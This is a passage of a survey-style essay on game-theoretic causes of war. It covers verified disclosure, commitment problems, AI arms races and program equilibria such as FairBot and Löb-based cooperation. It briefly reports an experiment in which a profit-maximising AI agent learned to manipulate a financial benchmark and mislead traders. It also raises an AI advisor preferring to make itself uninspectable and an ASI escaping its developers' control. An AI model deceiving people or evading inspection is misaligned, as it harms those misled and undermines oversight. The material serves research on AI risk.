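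- It is feasible, meaning that some joint plan, possibly including a lottery, would produce it.
- It is interim individually rational. Every type of every side gets at least as much as it could secure for itself if the others punished it as harshly as they could while keeping their own types secret from it.

In the worked case, these minimums are 0.64 for a strong A, 0.32 for a weak A and 0.384 for B. The two sides can therefore reach any peaceful division that gives each at least its minimum, however valuable the weak point would be to an attacker.

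The theorem shows that peace is possible, but not that the two sides will choose it. Some wasteful outcomes also meet both requirements, as do some peaceful terms that would leave B worse off than if there were no devices. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, country 2 gets a share equal to its chance of winning. Here that would give a strong A 0.8 and a weak A 0.4, leaving B with an average of 0.48 instead of the 0.524 it would expect without devices. B would still accept if A's device was set to fight otherwise, because B expects only 0.384 from war.

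In 2013, the economist Françoise Forges proved an earlier folk theorem for devices that can read each other but cannot prove their owners' types. A can then only report its type, so the terms must be incentive compatible, meaning no type would gain by reporting another. The terms above fail this test, since a weak A would get 0.68 by claiming to be strong and 0.34 by telling the truth. With verified disclosure, A's share depends on the type it has proved, and an A that refuses to prove anything counts as a deviator. A weak A would still prefer the strong type's share but cannot prove that it is strong, so DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the incentive compatibility constraint.

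Verified disclosure also removes the obstacle to guaranteed peace in the strong-or-weak case. Without proof, the two sides' minimum shares added up to 1.024, more than the total of 1 available, so no procedure could guarantee peace. If B can give each type of A its own minimum, A needs only 0.416 on average instead of 0.64. B still needs 0.384, so the minimums total 0.8, and the two sides can divide the full 0.2 that peace saves.

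Being able to prove private information can be valuable even if there is no weak point to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton borrow an example from Kovenock and colleagues in which two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids whether they win or lose, much as both states in an arms race pay for their weapons. Each firm privately knows what the prize is worth to it, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value, and their combined gain after paying their bids averages 0.33. If they could make binding agreements but prove nothing, they could agree to bid zero and toss a coin, which would raise the average to 0.50. If they could also prove their values, they could agree to give the prize to the firm with the higher value for a token bid, which would raise the average to almost 0.67. This last deal requires proof because the firm with the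 lower value would otherwise gain by lying.

The folk theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- Each side can reveal its exact type, and neither can fake it.
- Each device can read the other and really does control what its owner reveals and does.
- The devices bind their owners, so B cannot use its knowledge of the weak point later.
- Both sides start with the same estimate of how likely each type is.
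- Both trust a shared source of random numbers, in case the terms include a lottery.

DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency and power to commit. They also warned that AIs whose developers had not coordinated might be unable to understand each other's commitments, which could be implicit in a neural network's parameters.

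The devices in the theorem cooperate only with the exact devices specified in advance, so even a harmless difference between two programs would trigger punishment. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote a program that checks whether the other program discloses and cooperates. With a small probability ε, it discloses and cooperates without checking, which keeps two such programs from checking each other forever. A cheat can exploit this unchecked cooperation, but gains at most 1/(1 − ε)² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 0.01.

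### Letting copies do the inspecting

The code that contains A's strategy may also contain A's secrets, so B might discover the weak point by checking A's device before A has agreed to reveal anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that A could keep its strategy in a separate module and show B only that module.

If its code cannot be divided, they propose that both AIs place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies can read each other's entire code but cannot act outside the box. The copies work out what each device would do and disclose, and report this to the original AIs. If a copy tries to send out something that the other side's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside it. The AIs and their copies make all the decisions, so the AIs do not need a mediator.

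Clifton describes a version in which the copies send back only the private information needed to reach a bargain. In the worked case, they could report only that A should receive 0.68. B could infer from this that A is strong but would not learn where A's weak point is. Human inspectors can't protect A in this way, because they go home remembering what they have seen.

Both sides would have to trust the box and be sure that each copy was genuine. They would also need time to build the system. Clifton points out that opaque AIs may find it slow and difficult to design more transparent successors, and that an AI that tries could fall behind its rivals. This danger seems greatest early on, when several AIs are gaining power quickly.

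### When learning more makes war likelier

In these examples A knows its own strength from the start, but states often have to discover theirs through secret exercises, weapons tests or proxy wars. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models A's decision whether to do this. At first neither side knows how strong A is, and A can spend resources to find out in private. B then makes one final offer without knowing whether A has done so, and A accepts it or fights.

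If A would need a lot of resources to learn what war is worth to it, it does not try to find out. B offers exactly what war is worth to A on average, and A accepts, so two equally ignorant sides stay at peace. If A would need very few resources, it always finds out, and it fights whenever war turns out to be worth more to it than the offer. The risk of war is highest when A would need a moderate amount of resources.

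In one of the paper's numerical examples, each side loses the equivalent of a quarter of the good if they fight. The formulas then give a 17% chance of war if A gives up less than about 0.7% of the good to learn. The chance rises to 33% as that share approaches 6.25%, and falls to zero above that.

B's hard bargaining is partly responsible, because new information is most likely to change A's decision when A is only just willing to accept B's offer. B therefore gives A the strongest reason to investigate when it tries to keep everything the two sides would save by avoiding war. When learning is moderately costly, A investigates only some of the time, and B cannot tell whether it has. If uncertainty about A's strength is small compared with the cost of war, raising the cost of learning within this range makes war more likely overall. A investigates less often, which lowers the risk, but B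 also offers less, which raises the risk by more.

If A's strength is very uncertain, B may start a war by accident. B sometimes makes an offer so low that A would accept it only if it knew it was weak. An A that has not investigated its strength expects an average result from war, so it refuses. More learning can prevent wars in this case, because an A that discovers it is weak will accept the offer. In a second example, the chance of war jumps from 74% to 80% at the point where learning becomes just expensive enough that A sometimes skips it.

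The model is about states, but an AI that could simulate its own wars would learn its own strength at a lower cost. If simulation brought that cost down from prohibitive to moderate, the model would predict more wars. A further fall in the cost would reduce the risk of war but would not bring it back to zero.

In this model, A cannot prove what it has learned, so the results apply to cases where A learns privately and doesn't disclose what it finds. Gibilisco and colleagues think a state could plausibly show that it had investigated while keeping the findings secret, but they find it much less plausible that a state could prove its own ignorance when ignorance would get it a better offer. An AI whose memory rivals could inspect might be able to prove its ignorance, though it would also have to show that none of its copies had run the simulation.

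### Advisers who make things worse

Even honest, verified information can hurt the side it is meant to help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table gives both sides' payoffs.

| Attacker's choice | Defender's payoff if strong | Defender's payoff if weak | Attacker's payoff against a strong defender | Attacker's payoff against a weak defender |
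|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 0 | −10 | −2 | 3 |
| Minor | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| None | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

An attacker that does not know the defender's type expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none, so it chooses the minor attack and the defender gets 2. The outcome changes if an AI knows the defender's type, can prove it publicly and has the goal of helping the defender. When the defender is strong, the AI proves it and the attacker does not attack. But when the AI discloses nothing, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

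Unravelling works here as Grossman and Milgrom described, and it leaves the defender worse off. If the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing, the defender would get 2 again. An AI in the defender's position might therefore prefer to make itself impossible to inspect.

The example's result is harsher because it leaves out bargaining. If the two sides could transfer payoffs, a weak defender could give the attacker 4 to stay away. The defender would end up with −1 and the attacker with 4, which is better for both than a major attack. But the defender would have to trust the attacker to stay away afterward.

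Private advice can also hurt the player who receives it. In another game by Mattsson and colleagues, the defender can guess which of two equally likely states is true, or decline to guess. It loses 10 if it guesses wrong, so without help it declines. The attacker's response happens to suit the defender, who gets 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the true state, the defender always guesses correctly. The attacker knows about the AI and expects this, so it changes its move, and the defender gets 2.

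An AI adviser can sometimes do better by choosing which facts to reveal. Mattsson and colleagues describe a contest with four equally likely states. When everyone knows the state, the defender wins in two of them and the attacker wins in the other two. The defender's average payoff is 0.5 if the AI reveals everything, the same as without advice, but it rises to 0.75 if the AI reveals only the two states that favour the defender.

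### Why capable AIs may still keep secrets

Agents sometimes fail to share information because they cannot send enough of it or cannot send it quickly enough. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that as AI systems become more capable, these limits will probably matter less than the agents' incentives to keep secrets. It concludes that general progress in AI may not solve the problem by default, because bargaining under uncertainty often fails due to such incentives. In the strong-or-weak case, a more intelligent B would still offer 0.32, since that is the best offer it can make with what it knows.

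More capable agents may also become better at misleading others. The same survey describes an experiment by Shearer and colleagues in which an AI agent trained only to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading other traders about market conditions.

Progress in the abilities that conditional disclosure requires could make more difference. Clifton argues that agents who can both disclose conditionally and commit always have an efficient equilibrium available, so if they fail to disclose, disclosure must not be feasible. He also warns that small improvements in these abilities could make conflict worse, even if perfect versions would remove the problem. Conditional disclosure also works only if B keeps its promise after learning where A is vulnerable. When the two sides can't make such promises binding, war can result even if neither has secrets.

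## How commitment problems lead to war under full information

Even if A and B both know p and d, how those numbers will change, and what the other wants, a commitment problem can lead them to war. Fearon described three situations where this can happen: one side is growing stronger, a surprise attack gives an advantage, or the disputed good is itself a source of power. None of these depends on ignorance, so two AIs that had read all of each other's code would face them too, unless they could also bind themselves to keep an agreement.

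### A rival that is growing stronger

A preventive war is one that a declining power starts before its rival becomes too strong. Modeling it requires a dispute that lasts more than one round. Suppose the disputed good yields a benefit worth 1 each period, which the two sides divide anew each time. A war permanently settles who gets the benefits but destroys a fifth of them (d = 0.2). Both sides value a benefit next period at 99% of the same benefit now, so the discount factor, δ, is 0.99. The whole stream of benefits is therefore worth 1/(1 − δ) = 100 today.

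A's chance of winning a war is 0.4 now, but it will rise to 0.7 next period and stay there. A war now is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 = 32 to A and 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = 48 to B. Both would do better with a permanent division that gave A 40 and B 60, and A would promise B those terms to avoid an attack while it is weak.

B has no reason to believe the promise. From the next period on, A could get 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 by fighting, so it will accept nothing less, whatever it has promised. That leaves at most 44 for B. The most A can add is the entire good in the current period, which brings B's total to 1 + 0.99 × 44 = 44.56. B can get 48 by attacking now, so it attacks.

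| A's chance of winning from next period | What A could then get by fighting | The most B can get from peace | What B gets by fighting now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48 | 52.48 | 48 | Peace is possible |
| 0.7 | 56 | 44.56 | 48 | War |

### The inefficiency condition

Powell turned this reasoning into a general condition for war between fully informed sides. It has four terms:

- V is the value of all present and future benefits, here 100.
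- M<sub>A</sub>(t) is what A could secure by fighting in period t.
- M<sub>B</sub>(t) is what B could secure by fighting in period t.
- δ is the discount factor.

If A is the rising side, the most it can offer B now is the whole current benefit, 1, plus whatever A will be willing to leave B in the future, which is V − M<sub>A</sub>(t + 1), discounted by δ. B therefore fights if

M<sub>B</sub>(t) > 1 + δ[V − M<sub>A</sub>(t + 1)].

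Since 1 + δV is the same as V, this rearranges to

δM<sub>A</sub>(t + 1) − M<sub>A</sub>(t) > V − [M<sub>A</sub>(t) + M<sub>B</sub>(t)].

The left-hand side is the shift in power in one period, measured by how much more A can secure by fighting. The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives as much as it could get from war. War follows when the shift is larger than the surplus. In the worked case, the surplus is 100 − 80 = 20. If A's probability of winning rises to 0.7, the shift is 0.99 × 56 − 32 = 23.44, which exceeds the surplus. A rise to 0.6 produces a shift of only 15.52, which does not.

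Now let D be a lasting rise in A's chance of winning. As δ approaches 1, the condition becomes

D(1 − d) > d.

When d = 0.2, the threshold for D is 0.25. With δ = 0.99 and A starting at 0.4, it is slightly higher, at about 0.257, because A has one period to compensate B.

D can never be more than 1, so if war would destroy half of the good or more, no rise is large enough to meet this condition. A slower rise can also make peace possible. If A's rise to 0.7 took eight periods instead of one, A could give B the whole good throughout, and B would do slightly better by keeping the peace. With seven periods, B would still do slightly better by fighting.

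### What the declining side fears

Fearon concluded from his version of the model that B attacks because it expects a peace on much worse terms later, not because it expects A to attack. Both sides know exactly how power will shift, so the war does not come from a disagreement about strength. It depends on B's inability to commit as well as A's. If B could bind itself to fight next period rather than accept harsher terms, A could not use its new strength to get a better deal, and B would have no need to attack now.

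The First World War is his main example. German leaders accepted a serious risk of a general war in 1914 partly because they feared that Russia's military power was growing. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans, which German and Austrian leaders thought would endanger Austria-Hungary's stability. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but once it was stronger, it would have been tempted to put more pressure on Austria because Austria would have had to tolerate it.

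Fearon does not think Germany's fear of decline was enough to cause the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. He thinks the fear made them more willing to gamble, and that private information also contributed. It seems sensible to read most historical cases as a similar combination of the two causes. The historian A. J. P. Taylor went much further and wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

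The rising side can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. In the worked case, A would be better off if it could reliably limit its future chance of winning to 0.6.

### When it pays to strike first

Fearon's second form of commitment problem resembles the situation of two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce it, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot.

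Let f be the amount by which striking first raises a side's chance of winning. In an even contest with f = 0.3, if only one side strikes first, it wins with probability 0.8. If war destroys a fifth of the good and each side holds half in peacetime, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.16, 0.64 |
| **A attacks** | 0.64, 0.16 | 0.40, 0.40 |

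This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. If B waits, A gets 0.64 by attacking and 0.50 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 0.40 by attacking too and 0.16 by waiting. B faces the same choice, so both attack and each gets 0.40 instead of 0.50.

A different division of the good would not help. A needs at least 0.64 to resist the temptation to strike first, and so does B, but there is only 1 to share. In general, no division can deter both sides if

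2f(1 − d) > d.

When d = 0.2, this happens once f is above 0.125. Powell points out that the problem is again a shift in power. If A negotiates instead of attacking, B gets the chance to strike first, which suddenly worsens A's position.

Repeated play often makes cooperation possible in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player can punish a betrayal in later rounds. This does not work here if the victim of a surprise attack may not survive to punish the attacker.

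Fearon doubted that many wars start in quite this way. European leaders in 1914 had extreme ideas about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons, and they did not worry about the advantage of surprise until late in the crisis. He thought first-strike advantages did more harm by narrowing the range of stable deals. If f is 0.1 in the example, each side needs at least 0.48 to keep the peace, so A's share must lie between 0.48 and 0.52. Without a first-strike advantage, it could lie anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60. As before, a narrower range makes private information more dangerous.

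He also warned against treating all offensive advantages alike. A technology that makes attacking cheaper but victory no more likely narrows the bargaining range without creating a commitment problem. A technology that makes both total victory and total defeat more likely may even discourage war if states care most about survival.

### How such a war ends

If B attacks because it cannot trust A's promises, it is unclear why B would ever stop fighting and accept one. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) raise this objection to the whole theory in *The Armed Peace*. A decisive victory would solve the problem by eliminating one of the parties, but they calculate that 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended short of total military victory. For those wars, the theory must explain why the two sides could then make a bargain that had been impossible before.

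In one model, A and B fight one battle at a time and can negotiate between battles. Each battle uses up resources, and a side that attacks while the other is unprepared runs no risk of collapse in that battle. Both sides want to settle as soon as they can, which makes peace harder to keep because neither can deter a surprise attack by credibly threatening a long war. As the fighting destroys more, the sides have less to gain from continuing the war, and their threats become credible enough to support a settlement, though by then both may have lost more than the prize was worth.

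In this model, war occurs only if there is a large, rapid shift in power and the two sides cannot threaten each other with heavy enough losses. The model is only one possible account of how fighting restores trust, but it answers the objection without reintroducing private information.

### Stakes that are themselves a source of power

Some concessions greatly strengthen the side that receives them, which makes its next demand harder to refuse. Fearon's example is the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967. He also suggests that this problem may have contributed to the Winter War of 1939 between Finland and the Soviet Union. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more.

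In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell describes, concessions of this kind do not always lead to war. If each small piece of land changes the odds of winning only slightly, the stronger side takes one piece after another, and the weaker side would always rather give way than fight. War requires a sudden jump in the odds, which control of a mountain pass or a river might cause.

How large a jump in power must be to cause war depends on who sets the terms. Suppose B must decide whether to give up a ridge, which would lower its chance of winning by 0.1. With 100 at stake over time and d = 0.2, B would then expect 0.1 × 80 = 8 less from fighting later. If A makes all the offers, it leaves B with no more than B could expect from war. B therefore gains at most 1 by keeping the peace for another period but loses about 8 in future payoffs, so it fights. A much smaller jump would also cause war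 if both sides were patient enough.

If B makes the offers, it keeps the 20 that peace saves, so it would accept a loss of 8 rather than fight. B would fight only if its chance of winning fell by at least d/(1 − d), or 0.25. The threshold is the same for preventive war, since in both cases the loss from the shift in power must be at least as large as everything the two sides could save by not fighting.

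### The price of keeping the peace

Powell adds a mechanism that doesn't require a shift in power. The models so far include the losses from fighting but not the expense of arming. If A and B must spend heavily every year to deter each other, a war that removes the threat may look cheaper in the long run.

Suppose A and B each control half of the resources and each spend 0.12 of the total on arms every period. In peacetime each has 0.38 left to enjoy. A war that destroys a fifth of everything leaves the winner with 0.8 and no rival to deter, so an even chance of winning is worth 0.40. Both prefer war. When the two sides are patient, at least one of them wants to fight if

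d < m<sub>A</sub> + m<sub>B</sub> + (1 − d)g,

where m<sub>A</sub> and m<sub>B</sub> are their military spending and g is a measure of the advantage a side gains by arming for an attack while the other keeps to its peacetime forces. Even if g is zero, war is attractive once the cost of deterrence exceeds the cost of fighting. A treaty to disarm would be better than either, but each side would have to trust the other not to rearm.

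President Eisenhower considered this possibility in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He seems to have believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely might "drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship.

Powell also describes a version that arises inside one of the two states. Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning, with d = 0.2. The faction that governs A gets 90% of what A has if it stays in office and 10% if it loses office. Its chance of staying in office is 50% if it settles and 90% if it fights and wins. War is then worth about 0.39 to the faction, while a settlement is worth half of A's share. The faction would need a share of almost 0.79 for A to settle, but B will concede no more than 0.68, so they fight even though a unitary A would have settled. An organisation of AIs could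 have the same problem if the agents that controlled its decisions expected to lose control in peacetime.

### A race for advanced AI

Several researchers think competition between states over AI could produce a preventive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (Oscar Delaney, posting as OscarD, 2025) applies Fearon's theory to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. The first country to build ASI might outgrow the rest of the world, invent decisive new weapons or become able to disarm its rivals' nuclear forces. The post puts the probability above 50% that a country with sole possession of ASI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other states could then no longer punish it for breaking a treaty, so treaties signed beforehand would be worth little. A rival might accept the leader's ASI if it could be sure of keeping its sovereignty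 and sharing in the wealth. Since it cannot be sure, it may prefer to attack first. The post calls such a war pre-emptive, though in Fearon's terms it would be preventive.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a second reason for China to worry about an American lead. If the United States lost control of its ASI, the system might disempower both countries, which would be no better for China than American dominance.

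Under Powell's condition, if two states are evenly matched and one is about to become certain of victory (D = 0.5), the other will attack if war would destroy less than a third of what is at stake. A full nuclear war would destroy far more than that, but a state might expect a cyberattack or a strike on data centres to set its rival back without such a war. If it thought the strike had a one-in-five chance of escalating until nothing was left, and would otherwise do little damage, the expected loss would be about a fifth of what is at stake, which is below the threshold. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether an attack with a low expected loss could set the rival back.

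Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that states would try to stop a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not work, and the United States and China, which lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if its rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly. Leaders would then no longer dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Control of those chips would strengthen whoever had it, so Taiwan might also become the same kind of stake as the Golan Heights.

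### Would AI really shift power that far?

Fearon himself gives the main reply in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a well-prepared rival, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons almost at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs smuggled in by sea or land.

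If Fearon is right, D is small in the case that matters most, the conquest of a nuclear-armed state. A huge economic lead would not change this. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He therefore sees no sudden military advantage that would justify attacking a rival's AI programme. He allows that AI could help a state seize less vital territory, and that it might make nuclear forces easier to attack until their owners adapted. He concedes that his argument would fail against an AI capable of something like mind control.

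Another contributor to the same volume, Karl Mueller, replies that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a state that wrongly expects its rival to become invincible has the same motive for war as one that is right. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles, so mistakes in either direction seem likely. Mueller's point is strong, but if Fearon is right about the technology, a war over AI would come partly from bad information, not just from a commitment problem, and better inspection might prevent it.

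Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offer a framework of the variables that affect this risk. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that estimates of its size vary dramatically from one author to another.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. They think partial reassurance might be enough, because a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. If a rival gave each of these a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about 34%. The expected rise would then be 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.17, which is below the threshold of 0.25 in the worked case.

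Reassurance is much harder if the rival is certain that the advantage is coming. A government can stake its reputation on a promise, but a state that expected to dominate the world might not care about its reputation. Its intentions could also change as power came within reach or when new leaders took office, so even an honest promise might not reassure the rival. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to break its promise later.

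## Commitment by programs that read each other

People often make promises that depend on what others do or promise. The working paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of shops that promise to match a competitor's price and legal contracts, in which each party commits itself on condition that the other does too. Courts can enforce such promises between companies but not between governments. AIs might be able to make binding promises without a court. If A and B each hand their decisions to a program, and each program can read the other before it acts, both sides can see in advance how the other will respond to a betrayal.

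### Waiting only for a copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the text of the other players' programs as input and outputs an action. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could gain by replacing their own program while the others stayed the same. The idea relies on John von Neumann's point from the 1940s that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

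Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. The surprise-attack game is also a Prisoner's Dilemma, so if both sides use this program, both wait. Each side gets 0.50 if both wait and 0.40 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 0.64 and its victim 0.16, so without programs both attack.

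Suppose A and B both submit a program that waits if the other program is an exact copy and attacks otherwise. The programs match, so both wait and get 0.50. If A submits anything else, B's program detects the difference and attacks, which leaves A with 0.40 at most. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so waiting is an equilibrium.

This works however large the advantage of striking first is, because B's program responds to A's code rather than to A's attack. If A's program is written to attack, B's program attacks at the same moment, so A can no longer strike first. But each program must control its side's weapons, and neither owner may replace it after the other side has read it.

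The equilibrium is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to the code breaks it, even though a comment doesn't change what a program does. In the surprise-attack game, two equally peaceful programs that differed only by a comment would go to war. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, warn that a population of such programs would resemble an "all-out war between incompatible cliques". Programmers could add a list of acceptable opponents, but they would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

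### Waiting if there is a proof

Barasz and colleagues describe FairBot, a program based on unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev. FairBot bases its choice on what its opponent will do rather than on how the opponent's code is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version that considers only proofs up to a certain length, so that the search always ends.

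When two of these programs meet, A's waits only if it can prove that B's will wait, and B's waits only if it can prove that A's will. A complete proof would therefore seem to need infinitely many steps. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes the same difficulty with the rule "share if they would share with me". Two players who follow this rule could both share or both refuse, and either outcome would be consistent with it. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the programs would do. After a few minutes of discussion, around 95% predicted that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

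Both programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that include the usual axioms of arithmetic. For such a system, □W is the claim that the system contains a proof of W. Löb's theorem states that if the system can prove □W → W ("if W has a proof, then W is true"), it can also prove W.

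Let W be the statement that both programs wait. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If W has a proof, each program will find it, learn that the other will wait, and wait too. This follows from the code, so the system can prove □W → W.
2. Logicians know how to write sentences that refer to themselves. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, then both programs wait."
3. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can then also prove that Ψ has a proof, and the two facts together give a proof of W.
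4. By step 1, a proof of W makes both programs wait. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs wait. That is exactly what Ψ states, so these steps have proved Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, step 3 supplies a proof of W. Both programs find it, and both wait.

The programs don't have to work through the infinite regress, because a single self-referring sentence replaces it. Both wait rather than attack because each searches for a proof that the other will wait, not for a proof that the other will attack.

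Waiting is again an equilibrium in the surprise-attack game. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, B's program never waits for an opponent that is going to attack, so A cannot get 0.64 and can do no better than the 0.50 it already has. Barasz and colleagues show that the programs can cooperate without being identical, even if they use different programming languages or, within limits, different formal systems.

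FairBot also cooperates with an opponent that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, since FairBot could get more by defecting. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but in the surprise-attack game it would attack a pacifist.

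Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could use the same kind of reasoning. Two organisations, each with a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, could inspect each other and sign a "cooperative affidavit" predicting that both will cooperate. The prediction would come true because both sides had read it, even though the affidavit would not be a contract and would add no enforcement.

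### A trusting rule that ends in war

A seemingly friendlier program waits unless it finds a proof that the other side will attack. Yet Critch and colleagues also use Löb's theorem to show that two such programs attack each other if they can search through long enough proofs. If there is a proof that both will attack, both will find it and attack. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists.

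Critch and colleagues warn that two institutions may be cooperating mainly because they do not understand each other well enough to predict betrayal. If they open their records to inspection, each may find grounds to expect an attack and act on them. The researchers advise institutions to switch from "cooperate unless we expect betrayal" to "cooperate once we know they will" before becoming transparent.

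### Waiting after a simulation

Proofs may be hard to find in practice. A program that checks every possible string of text in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that a program can try likely proofs first. If the proof of mutual cooperation is at the top of the list, the search takes a fraction of a second. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, raise the more serious problem that it may be impossible to prove anything about what an opponent will do if it is a large neural network. Glass notes that proof-based cooperation has so far worked only for programs written in a language designed for the purpose.

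Running an opponent is often easier than proving things about it. But if A's program simulates B's, and B's responds by simulating A's, neither simulation ever ends. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that occasionally cooperates without looking. In the surprise-attack game it would work like this:

1. With a small probability ε, wait.
2. Otherwise, run the other side's program against this one and copy what it does.

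When two of these programs meet, A's simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on until one happens to wait without simulating the other. Each earlier program in the chain then copies the wait, so both sides always wait. If the chance of waiting without simulating, ε, is 0.1, each side needs nine nested simulations on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

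The value of ε has to be small enough that nobody can profit from the unchecked cooperation. An A that always attacks would catch B waiting with probability ε and get 0.64. The rest of the time B would attack too, and A would get 0.40. Attacking does not pay if

0.64ε + 0.40(1 − ε) ≤ 0.50,

which means that ε can be at most about 0.42. If war destroyed only 2% of the good instead of 20%, the limit would fall to about 0.034, and the programs would need at least 28 nested simulations on average. Peace is therefore more expensive to compute when war is less destructive.

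This table gives A's payoff against each of the three programs.

| B's program | A submits the same program | A always attacks | A submits a harmless rewrite of B's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits only for an exact copy | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Waits if it finds a proof | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50, if the proof is short enough to find |
| Simulates, with ε = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.424 | 0.50 |

A and B might also choose different designs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) proves that the simulating program and the proof-seeking one cooperate. The simulating program either waits outright or copies its opponent, so it is certain to wait if the proof-seeking program does. A proof that the simulating program will wait would therefore make its own conclusion true, and Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists. PrudentBot can also cooperate with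 both if its second test allows for the small chance that the simulating program cooperates whatever its opponent does. The copy-matching program still fights all the others.

Simulation gets harder when there are more than two powers. If every program simulates two others, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the total can grow without limit unless ε is at least one half. A program could pick one opponent at random to simulate, but if that opponent attacked, the program might be unable to distinguish unprovoked aggression from punishment of another program. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations can go. They also prove that without a shared sequence, simulation cannot support every outcome that copy-matching can.

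### The commitment folk theorem

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for any number of players: programs can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the minimum it would get under punishment. In the proof, all players again submit identical programs. If one player submits a different program, all the other programs punish that player.

Kalai's group extended the idea from computer programs to commitment devices of any kind. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, use an example about two people planning a holiday to explain that conditional promises can be circular. In the surprise-attack game, suppose A commits to do whatever B does, while B commits to do the opposite of what A does. No pair of actions satisfies both commitments. If each side instead commits to do what the other does, two pairs satisfy both commitments, one in which both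 wait and one in which both attack.

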